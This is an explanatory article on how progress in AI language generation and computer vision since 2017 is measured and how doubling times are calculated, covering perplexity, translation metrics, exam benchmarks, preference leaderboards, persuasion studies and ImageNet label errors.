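# Progress in language generation and computer vision since 2017, and how fast these capabilities have doubled

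## What does it mean to say that a capability has doubled?

Language generation is the production of text by computer, including translations, summaries, answers to questions, stories and program code. Computer vision is the extraction of information from images and video, such as which animal a photograph shows, and many people now use the term for generating pictures and film too. Both fields rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts using examples. Both have improved a great deal since 2017. Executives, journalists and researchers often summarise that improvement as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to become twice as large, assuming it grows exponentially.

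Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave a widely reported doubling time in *Ignite Keynote* (19 November 2024). He recalled that computing performance had doubled every 18 months under Moore's law, and said that with AI "we've now started to see that doubling every six months or so". He didn't specify a metric, but the headline of Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* described this as a doubling of AI "capabilities".

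Nadella made the claim on at least five occasions, always with a period of six months, but he didn't always say the same thing was doubling. In May 2024 it was the "scaling laws" of neural networks, the empirical rules that link a model's performance to the resources used to train it, though in *Microsoft Build 2024* (2024) Nadella said only "these things". In Berlin that October it was first performance and then, a few sentences later, "tokens or performance per dollar per watt", according to the transcript of Nadella and Spataro's *AI Tour Keynote* (2024). In Nadella's *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote* (2025), which followed the Ignite speech, it was capacity. On Microsoft's (2025) earnings call in April 2025, it was "model capabilities". These are very different quantities, and a few terms help to tell them apart.

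### Models, compute and benchmarks

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities come from training on existing text. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) gives the example of "home" and "run". The more text a model trains on, the more sentences that text contains in which "run" follows "home", many of them about baseball.

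Perplexity measures a language model's uncertainty about the next word or token of real text, and lower is better. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the successive words of a three-word passage. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and perplexity is its inverse, 4. The model's average uncertainty is therefore the same as for a choice among four equally likely words.

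An image classifier assigns each picture a label from a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The items may be photographs with labels, exam questions with answers, or sentences with reference translations.

The transformer is the network design behind most familiar language models. Earlier translation systems typically read a sentence one word at a time while updating a running summary, or processed it through a small sliding window. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped both methods and kept only attention, a calculation that weighs each word in a passage directly against the others. On a standard English-to-German test, their system scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, more than 2 points above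 the best earlier result. It also trained much faster, because many of its calculations can run at the same time. Researchers later applied the design to images.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of such figures, puts the 2017 Transformer at 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, at 3.1 × 10²³. GPT-3 therefore used about 42,000 times as much training compute.

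### The formula

If a quantity grows exponentially, two measurements suffice to find its doubling time:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(later value / earlier value)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A quantity that grows fourfold in two years has doubled twice, so the formula gives a doubling time of one year. If the quantity is shrinking, the result is negative, and its absolute value is the halving time.

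A doubling time calculated from only two models is also unreliable, because it depends heavily on which two are chosen. Between the Transformer and GPT-3, which came 35.5 months later, training compute doubled every 2.3 months. Between GNMT, a translation system from September 2016 that Google trained with 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, and GPT-3, compute grew 47-fold in 44 months, which is a doubling every 7.9 months. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the original Transformer was small for its time and GNMT was large. The usual remedy is to fit a trend through many models, as Epoch AI does. Its estimate of 4.4-fold growth a year since 2010 implies a doubling every 5.6 months.

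Nadella's line that "AI performance doubles every six months" most likely comes from a chart of how much arithmetic developers put into their models. The chart does not measure how well the models write or see. 吉田's *Microsoft Build 2024 キーノート日本語訳* (2024), a Microsoft employee's Japanese translation of the May 2024 keynote slides, includes a slide headed "scaling laws". It plots the training compute of machine-learning systems since 1950 and credits the data to Epoch AI. The growth rate it gives for the deep-learning era is 4.1-fold a year, which the formula converts to a doubling every 5.9 months. Epoch AI published the same rate for 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6, or doublings every 5.5 to 6.4 months. The slide was probably on screen when Nadella spoke the line, judging by its place near the start of the deck.

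The formula suits training compute because compute has a true zero (no operations at all) and no ceiling. The same is true of the number of transistors on a chip, which Moore's law originally described. Most benchmark scores have a ceiling and no true zero.

### One improvement, several doubling times

If an image classifier's accuracy on a benchmark rose from 80% to 90% in four years, the formula would give a doubling time of 23.5 years. But doubling an accuracy of 80% would bring it to 160%, which is impossible because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

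The error rate halves in four years, from 20% to 10%. This description is at least coherent, because the error rate can keep halving (to 5%, then 2.5%) without passing zero.

Progress can also be measured by the odds of a correct answer, which are the number of right answers per wrong one. At 80% accuracy the odds are 4 to 1, and at 90% they are 9 to 1. A rise from 4 to 9 in four years is a doubling every 3.4 years. Odds start from a true zero and have no upper limit, so they can keep doubling as long as the classifier improves.

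All three calculations use the same classifier. Someone writing a press release could truthfully say that it makes half as many mistakes or that it has gained ten points, and the two claims would give readers different ideas of how fast the field is moving.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) discusses a further difficulty with real benchmarks, which is that the meaningful range of scores is often narrower than the nominal 0% to 100%. On a balanced test with two possible labels, random guessing scores 50% on average, so 50% represents no ability. Even a perfect model may be unable to reach 100% if some of the test labels are wrong.

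Both corrections change the results substantially in the invented example. If the classifier faces a two-way choice, its score above chance rises from 30 points to 40, and the "doubling time" of accuracy drops from 23.5 years to 9.6, though another doubling would still give an impossible score. If instead 5% of the labels are wrong, the best attainable score is 95%, so the avoidable error falls from 15 points to 5 and halves in 2.5 years instead of four. Few benchmarks come with a careful count of their wrong labels, and near the top of the scale the halving time can depend mostly on that count.

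### Why scores flatten near the top

There is a standard way of relating a test score to an underlying ability. It gives each model an ability and each test item a difficulty, and makes the chance of success depend only on ability minus difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. When ability is far below difficulty, the chance is close to zero and hardly changes as the model improves. It rises steeply as ability approaches and passes difficulty, then flattens again near 100%. The odds of success are e raised to the power of ability minus difficulty, so equal steps in ability multiply the odds by the same factor, and a step of 0.69 (ln 2) doubles them.

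The table follows a model that starts level with the difficulty of a test and then improves by that same step six times.

| Odds of a correct answer | Accuracy | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50.0% | |
| 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 13.3 points |
| 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 8.9 points |
| 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 5.2 points |
| 32 to 1 | 97.0% | 2.9 points |
| 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 1.5 points |

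Ability rises at a constant pace from top to bottom, while the gain in accuracy shrinks from almost 17 points to less than 2. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that progress had nearly stopped. The model is idealised. Actual benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which stretches the curve, and mislabelled items cap it below 100%.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. To look for saturation in both fields, Ott and colleagues gathered results on 3,765 benchmarks, 1,318 for language and 2,447 for vision, from Papers With Code, a public repository. They traced each benchmark's record score over time and kept the curves with at least five successive records spread over at least a year. An algorithm then sorted the remaining 1,079 curves, from 654 benchmarks, by shape. The record kept growing in 460 curves, came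 close to its final level early and then barely moved in 378, and stayed flat for a long time before jumping in the other 241.

A little over a third of the curves levelled off early, but they may not all be saturated. Ott and colleagues measured each curve against the best result anyone had reported, so a benchmark stuck at 60% looks the same as one stuck at 99%. A record can also stand still because researchers have lost interest or temporarily run out of ideas. Ott and colleagues also estimated that the repository held only about a third of the record-setting results.

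The three shapes resemble the lower, middle and upper stretches of a logistic curve, and steady improvement on tests of different difficulty could produce all of them. Ott and colleagues did not fit such a curve, though, and they interpreted the late jumps as possible breakthroughs. Their data cannot show which explanation is right.

In language, large jumps in record scores clustered around 2018 and 2019, soon after the transformer appeared, and from 2019 researchers stopped setting new records on many benchmarks. In image classification, where deep learning had taken hold by 2013, they were still setting new records well into 2021. Ott and colleagues used ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, as their example of continuous growth. Four years later, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cited ImageNet as a benchmark on which most new models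 score near the ceiling.

Akhtar and colleagues studied only text. They compared the best model with the fifth best on each of 60 language benchmarks in current use. Their saturation index is e^−R², where R is the gap between the two models' scores divided by its standard error (the size of gap that chance alone might produce). The index approaches 1 when the leading models are indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size.

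The count of 29 depends on one technical choice. To stop the largest tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in each test with its square root. For example, if the best model scores 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 88%, the benchmark is treated as having 100 questions and gets an index of 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions counted, the index would be practically zero, because a two-point gap on that many questions is very unlikely to be luck. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full counts, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, so the ranking is much safer to use than the headline figure of "nearly half".

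Once a benchmark saturates, models' scores on it carry little information about how fast they are improving, and measuring further progress requires a harder test. A long record of progress in language or vision therefore always combines different benchmarks. There is no fixed way to convert a percentage on one benchmark into a percentage on the next, which makes doubling times hard to calculate.

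### What can double

Published doubling and halving times in AI mostly concern one of four kinds of quantity.

Inputs are the most straightforward quantities to apply the formula to, because they are plain counts. The main example is training compute, and others are spending on chips and the amount of training text. These counts don't measure how much performance a given input produces.

A second approach holds performance fixed and measures the compute or money needed to reach it. Henshall reports an Epoch estimate that better algorithms contribute as much every nine months as a doubling of the computing budget. By that estimate, the compute needed for a fixed result halves every nine months. Prices can also be used to measure progress. On the April 2025 call, Nadella said that Microsoft's cost per token had more than halved, but a cheaper token counts as this kind of progress only if the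 model is at least as good as before.

Researchers can also measure the difficulty of the tasks a model completes, if they have a scale of difficulty with a true zero. One such scale is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. In July 2025, Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* reported that the "abilities" of language models were doubling every seven months. The quantity that doubled was a length of time, which researchers call the time horizon. They had given models tasks that take people longer and longer, and recorded how reliably the models finished them. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, and the measurement does not depend on whether it also requires twice the ability.

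Prose and pictures often have no single right answer, but progress in them can be measured by the odds that people prefer a model's output. People compare two outputs side by side without knowing which model made which, and choose the better one. A model that wins two out of three comparisons against a fixed rival has odds of 2 to 1. If a later version wins four out of five against the same rival, the odds have doubled to 4 to 1. The later version does not necessarily write twice as well, because even a slight advantage can produce very high odds if almost all readers agree on it.

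Points on an index belong to none of these groups. Several organisations combine many benchmarks into one number per model, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index, but a score of 20 does not mean that a model is twice as capable as one with a score of 10. The logistic formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to the ability of every model and to the difficulty of every item leaves each predicted score unchanged. The rise from 10 to 20, formerly a doubling, then becomes a rise from 110 to 120, or 9%. Likewise, a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the two readings are 68° and 50°.

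Differences in rating points are meaningful because a fixed difference multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. On the chess rating scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 in the expected score. A gain of about 120 points therefore doubles the odds, whether a player climbs from 1,000 to 1,120 or from 2,000 to 2,120.

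## How much better has machine-written language become since 2017?

### Predicting the next word

Perplexity provides a long record of progress, mostly on two collections of text, the Penn Treebank (here, *Wall Street Journal* articles) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). In August 2017, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher) reported a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank for a leading system of the time, a recurrent network, the older design that reads one word at a time. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported 35.8 for OpenAI's GPT-2, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported 20.5 for GPT-3.

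*Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2017) reported a perplexity of 37.2 on WikiText-103, the larger version of WikiText. GPT-2 reached 17.5. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022) reported 7.2 for Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. From the first score to the last, perplexity halved about every 23 months on both benchmarks.

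The Penn Treebank comparison understates the progress of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because the 2017 network had trained on Penn Treebank articles before its test and they had not. On WikiText, the later models may have had an unfair advantage, because their training data included much of Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues left WikiText out of their results for that reason, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned that overlap might make Chinchilla look better than it is.

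Perplexity can't fall to 1, because people's writing isn't fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of", a writer might choose coffee, tea or soup, and even a perfect model can only give each word its true probability. If four continuations are equally likely, the lowest possible perplexity at that point is 4. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the lowest possible perplexity on their training text by training more than 400 models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the models' errors. For an infinitely large model with infinite data, the curve gives a perplexity of about 5.4 per token.

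Perplexity has a floor, so a halving time for it is misleading. Suppose the floor is 5 and a model's perplexity is 10. Halving the model's avoidable uncertainty (the logarithm of 10/5) lowers its perplexity to 7.1. Halving that uncertainty again lowers perplexity to 5.9, which is still more than half the original 10.

Few developers of frontier models now publish perplexity on these texts, though researchers still use it as a fixed benchmark when they estimate how much compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether an answer is true or a story is worth reading. Translation is easier to judge, because the source text determines what the output should mean.

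### Translation

BLEU counts how many of a translation's words, and runs of two to four words, also appear in a human reference translation, and it penalises output that is too short. The original transformer scored 28.4 on an English-to-German test in 2017. On the same test, *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov et al., 2018) reported 35.0, and *Lessons on Parameter Sharing across Layers in Transformers* (Takase and Kiyono, 2021) reported 35.1.

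Translation kept improving after 2018, but BLEU was a poor measure of the improvement. It penalizes good translations that use different words from the reference, and this problem is worst for single passages. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, compares automatic scores with human ratings from this year's evaluation at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. For whole systems, scores from a version of BLEU matched human ratings almost as well as those from the best AI judge (0.885 against 0.924, where 1 is perfect). For individual passages, the BLEU version's correlation with human ratings was 0.57, against 0.74 for the best AI judge.

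Newer metrics, which developers train to imitate human ratings, also rank translations poorly when all of them are good. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took eight translations of each text from the 2025 competition and compared several rankings of them with the human one. They used Kendall's tau, which is 100% when two rankings agree on every pair and 0% when they agree on only half. For English-to-Chinese translation, the best of these metrics scored 5%, which means it ordered about 53 pairs in 100 correctly. The best AI judge scored 23%, which is still weak.

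Human raters disagree too. When Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations on a scale of 0 to 100, their scores for a typical translation had a standard deviation of almost 16 points.

Human rating is the standard at WMT, where people assess systems on newly collected texts. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best English-to-Spanish output was close to flawless, while speech was the hardest material. The organisers chose harder documents the following year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported that human translations made the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, while the best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, won in 14. In most pairs, raters therefore preferred at least one system's output to the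 professional translation. This doesn't show that machines surpass the best human translators, because the quality of each human translation depends on who produced it.

The 2026 competition covered 23 translation directions, and under its plan, annotators would compare systems' translations directly. The competition is less useful for comparing machines with people, because WMT (2026) planned to encourage its reference translators to start from machine output and to provide no human reference for many language pairs.

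AI judges gave the strongest current models scores near the top of the scale on the WMT26 texts. In the Tencent report, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 92.6 out of 100, Qwen3.8-Max 91.3 and GPT-6.1-Sol 89.5, all with extended reasoning on. Microsoft's commercial translator scored 66.5. But these scores came from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself and another Qwen model. A third judge, from OpenAI, scored the three leaders within two points of one another.

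The apparent pace of improvement also depends on the choice of judge. Between Tencent's second- and third-generation models, the shortfall from a perfect score fell by 47% according to the first pair of judges and by 23% according to the other. A halving time calculated from either figure would depend as much on the judges as on the translation models.

Scores from different years can't be joined into one curve, because the texts and raters change. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the AI company Cohere, describes an expanded version of the 2024 test as mostly solved by top systems and much easier than the 2026 test.

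*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples, in 109 languages, that machines tend to mistranslate, with written rules for what a correct translation must do. Contributors could submit an example only if most of the translation systems on the platform (typically eight out of ten) broke at least one rule. One English sentence says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Leading systems translated "nurses" into Czech with a feminine word, although the sentence makes clear that they are men.

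On a particularly hard subset of 911 texts, 37% to 44% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations passed, depending on which model checked the rules, compared with under 4% of Google Translate's. At least 90% of human translations passed, largely because an example could enter the collection only if its human translation had passed.

The benchmark doesn't measure everyday quality, and Zouhar and colleagues don't claim it does. They also asked 22 bilingual annotators to rate a sample of 317 examples. The annotators gave human translations an average of 81 and Gemini's 77 when they couldn't see the rules, and 91 and 68 when they could. So even fluent readers can easily miss much of the remaining gap between human and machine translation unless someone points it out.

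### Exams as a substitute for writing

Because prose is hard to score, developers have often reported tests of understanding instead. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) combines eight tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. A strong model of the time scored about 70, and people scored 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score in January 2021 with 90.3, 20 months after the benchmark appeared. By late 2022 the record was 91.3, and the test could measure little further progress.

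Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the MMLU benchmark in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology, and random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 92% in September 2024.

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the odds of a correct answer on MMLU rose from 0.8 to 6.4, doubling every 11 months. From GPT-4 to o1, the doubling time was closer to two years. But o1 was already close to the highest score the test allows, so the longer doubling time doesn't show that progress halved in speed. Gema, Leang and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that 6.5% of the questions contain errors, including wrong answers in the key. Stanford University's annual survey, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, listed MMLU among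 the saturated benchmarks.

Neither exam requires good writing. A model can get a perfect score on MMLU by answering each question with a single letter. The scores show that by 2024 many models had the knowledge needed for a competent essay, but not whether they could write one.

### Can readers tell?

Brown and colleagues tested whether readers could tell GPT-3's news articles from those written by people. They gave the model the headlines and subtitles of 25 news stories and had it write articles of about 200 words. Each quiz mixed real articles with the output of a single model. About 80 Americans took each quiz and rated how likely it was that a person had written each article. For comparison, one quiz used deliberately bad text from a small model with extra randomness.

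Readers identified the bad text 86% of the time. They identified text from the smallest ordinary version of GPT-3 76% of the time and text from the largest 52% of the time, barely above the 50% they would get by guessing. Their accuracy was also 52% in a follow-up with articles of about 500 words.

How well people can detect machine-written prose depends heavily on who is reading. In 2020 hardly anyone outside the field had seen much of it. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) showed 300 articles, half of them written by newer and stronger models, to five frequent users. Their majority vote was wrong about only one. They noticed words that models overuse, formulaic structure and a lack of originality. Detection rates from 2020 and 2025 can't supply a doubling time, because models had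 become better writers in those years while experienced readers had learned what to look for.

Conversation is a harder test because the judge can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had each participant chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. The 284 participants, a mix of students and online workers, played 1,023 rounds. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the person. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements into questions, 23% of the time.

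The two successful models had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5's rate dropped to 36%, so the instructions accounted for much of the success. The experiment shows that a 2025 model could pass as a stranger in a brief chat when told how to behave. It provides less evidence about longer conversations or the quality of the writing.

### Persuasion

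Persuasion can be measured, so researchers can use it to compare machine writing with experts' writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

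The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

Ordinary workers moved opinion by 4.7 points relative to the control group, tournament winners by 7.2, debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 12.9. A later experiment tested 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and AI moved opinion by 5.9 points more than they did.

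In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassing firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

AI's advantage over human debaters came mostly from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as debaters who had received eight hours of coaching, and its checkable claims fell from 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

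When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original chat.

AI systems from 2025 and 2026 were about as persuasive in text as some of the world's best debaters when limited to human length and speed, and clearly more persuasive without those limits. No one ran the same experiment with models from 2017 or 2020, so the rate of improvement cannot be calculated.

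### Preference ratings and their doubling time

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best candidate for estimating a doubling time in general-purpose writing. On this public website, which began in 2023, a visitor types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a statistical model to all the votes at once to produce ratings on the scale used in chess, where each 120 points of lead doubles a model's odds of winning.

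On the February 2025 leaderboard, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 had a rating of 1,186, and xAI's newly released Grok 3 led with 1,402. The 216-point gap equals 1.8 doublings in 23 months, or one doubling every 13 months. With that gap, voters would be expected to prefer Grok 3's answer to GPT-4's in about 78 of 100 comparisons.

Both of those ratings come from the same day's table. GPT-4 was rated 1,274 when it joined the leaderboard in May 2023, and it lost 88 points over the next two years although the model hadn't changed. A rating measures a model against its rivals, and the rivals, the voters and the site's statistical method had all changed. Comparing the leader's published score in May 2023 with the leader's in February 2025 would give a gain of only 128 points, and a doubling time of 20 months instead of 13. Later scores are also hard to compare with earlier ones. Google announced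 a rating of 1,501 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but by then LMArena had switched its default to a calculation that adjusts for style.

LMArena made that adjustment because voters tend to reward presentation. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the site, estimated how much an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type affected its chances of winning votes, and found that length mattered most. After they corrected for style, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. A developer could therefore gain points, and shorten the apparent doubling time, by making a model's answers longer.

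Selective testing can also inflate the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had been able to test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest would on average have been about 20 points too high, equal to two months of progress at the rate just calculated. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of the site's data, which they could use to train models for the kind of request its visitors make. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and said that its rules allowed any developer to test models before release.

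Reporting rating gaps as percentages can mislead, because the rating scale has no true zero. The AI Index wrote that the gap between the first and tenth models had narrowed from 11.9% to 5.4%. At a rating of around 1,400, a 5.4% gap is about 75 points. With that lead, the top model would be expected to win about 61% of its comparisons with the tenth, a larger advantage than "5.4%" suggests.

A reasonable estimate is thus that the odds of winning a vote doubled every thirteen months between early 2023 and early 2025, on the requests that LMArena's visitors happened to make. Most of those requests call for a short answer that the visitor can judge in a minute or so, so longer and more original writing needs other tests.

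### Long and original writing

Models in early 2025 had trouble writing long texts. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for texts of 16 to 8,192 words. Most came reasonably close to the target for short texts, but their performance dropped sharply beyond a certain length. Almost none could produce texts as long as their developers advertised. These models are now more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

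The similarity of models' answers may be harder to fix. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 requests that have many good answers and compared what different models wrote. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. A reader who saw a single answer might find it good, and so might a voter on LMArena. The repetition is noticeable only when someone reads many answers side by side, which people giving preference ratings are never asked to do.

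*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages written by trained writers and AI models in the style of 50 well-known authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions. That suggests the flat style of ordinary chatbots comes largely from how companies train them and isn't a fixed limit of the technology. But the passages were no longer than about 450 words, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a model could sustain a plot or an argument for the length of a book.

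The 2026 translation results point to a related weakness in more recent models, which often fail to identify what makes a text difficult. Language models passed an average of 7% of the hard examples that Zouhar and colleagues collected. When the researchers included the rules for each example in the request, the average rose to 90%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it rose only to 13%. Some of the examples depend on a pun, and a model that doesn't recognise the pun translates the words correctly but loses the joke.

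## How much better has computer vision become since 2017?

Computer vision systems improved at recognising objects, answering questions about pictures and generating images at different times after 2017. Recognition was already good that year, and scores on its standard tests have since levelled off. Most of the measured progress in answering questions came after 2023. Generation changed most visibly, from blurry thumbnails to high-definition video with sound, but is the hardest of the three to score.

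### Recognition

ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, including "school bus" and more than a hundred breeds of dog. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which a model's first choice matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the model's five best guesses.

Google's NASNet reached a top-1 accuracy of 82.6% in July 2017. Google's Noisy Student had reached 88.4% by June 2020, and *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, by another Google team, reported 91.1% in February 2023. Accuracy has improved only slightly since then. Applying the halving-time formula to the error rates gives a usable first estimate of how fast computer vision has improved.

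| Period | Labels | Error at start | Error at end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 to June 2020 | original | 17.4% | 11.6% | 5.0 years |
| June 2020 to February 2023 | original | 11.6% | 8.9% | 6.9 years |
| July 2017 to February 2023 | original | 17.4% | 8.9% | 5.8 years |
| July 2017 to June 2020 | corrected in 2020 | 12.4% | 9.5% | 7.4 years |

ImageNet error on the original labels has halved about every six years since 2017, which is much slower than the doubling times executives quote. The last row compares the same two models as the first row but uses better labels, which makes the halving time almost 50% longer.

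One reason to doubt that the gains were real was that researchers had compared and tuned their models on the same 50,000 photographs for years, so newer models might only have been better adapted to those photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source. They used photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions.

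Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 points. The model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-5 accuracy fell by about six points, which Recht and colleagues equated with five years of progress.

But the models ranked in almost the same order on both tests, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Newer models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if they had merely adapted to the old photographs. The improvement was therefore real, at least up to 2018.

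The absolute scores were much less reliable, because they depended on which photographs were in the test. When Recht and colleagues built a test from only the easiest of their candidate photographs, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. A model near the maximum score on one set of photographs can therefore still have plenty of room to improve on a slightly harder set. If their straight-line relationship still holds at 91.1%, well above the scores they fitted it to, the best model would get about 81% on the new photographs. Error on those photographs would then have halved every 9.6 years.

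The second doubt concerned the labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the old photographs. They took candidate labels from six models, added the original label, and asked five people whether each one applied. A photograph could keep several labels, and any of them counted as a correct answer. They dropped the 3,163 photographs left with no label.

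When Beyer and colleagues graded the original labels as if they were a model's answers, the labels scored only 90.0%. The model Noisy Student scored 90.6%, so its answers matched what people saw in the photographs more often than the original labels did.

Recent gains were also smaller when measured with the new labels. A one-point gain on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Part of the remaining gain came from learning the labelling habits of the people who built ImageNet. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet categories. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official one about 30% of the time, while Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time.

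Volkov, Kisel and colleagues then relabelled the photographs more thoroughly in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They trained seven annotators, revised the category definitions and drew a box around each object that a viewer would notice at once. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. In 4,150 photographs the original label is wrong but another category fits, and another 1,886 photographs show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs have more than one valid label.

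A classifier that always named something really in the photograph could therefore score at most 88% on the original labels. In practice it would score less, because it would often name a valid object other than the official one. Noisy Student had passed 88% by 2020. Measured from that ceiling, the avoidable error fell from 5.4 points in 2017 to below zero in 2020, so it has no halving time.

Models can pass the ceiling because their training photographs were labelled by the same process, and they learned to reproduce its mistakes. Figures published by Volkov and colleagues allow an estimate of how often this happens. EVA-02, one of the strongest ImageNet classifiers, scored 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones, leaving out photographs with no valid label. To score that high on the old labels, it must have reproduced the old label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 photographs where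 that label was invalid. On photographs with a single valid label that matched the old one, its error rate was only 3.1%.

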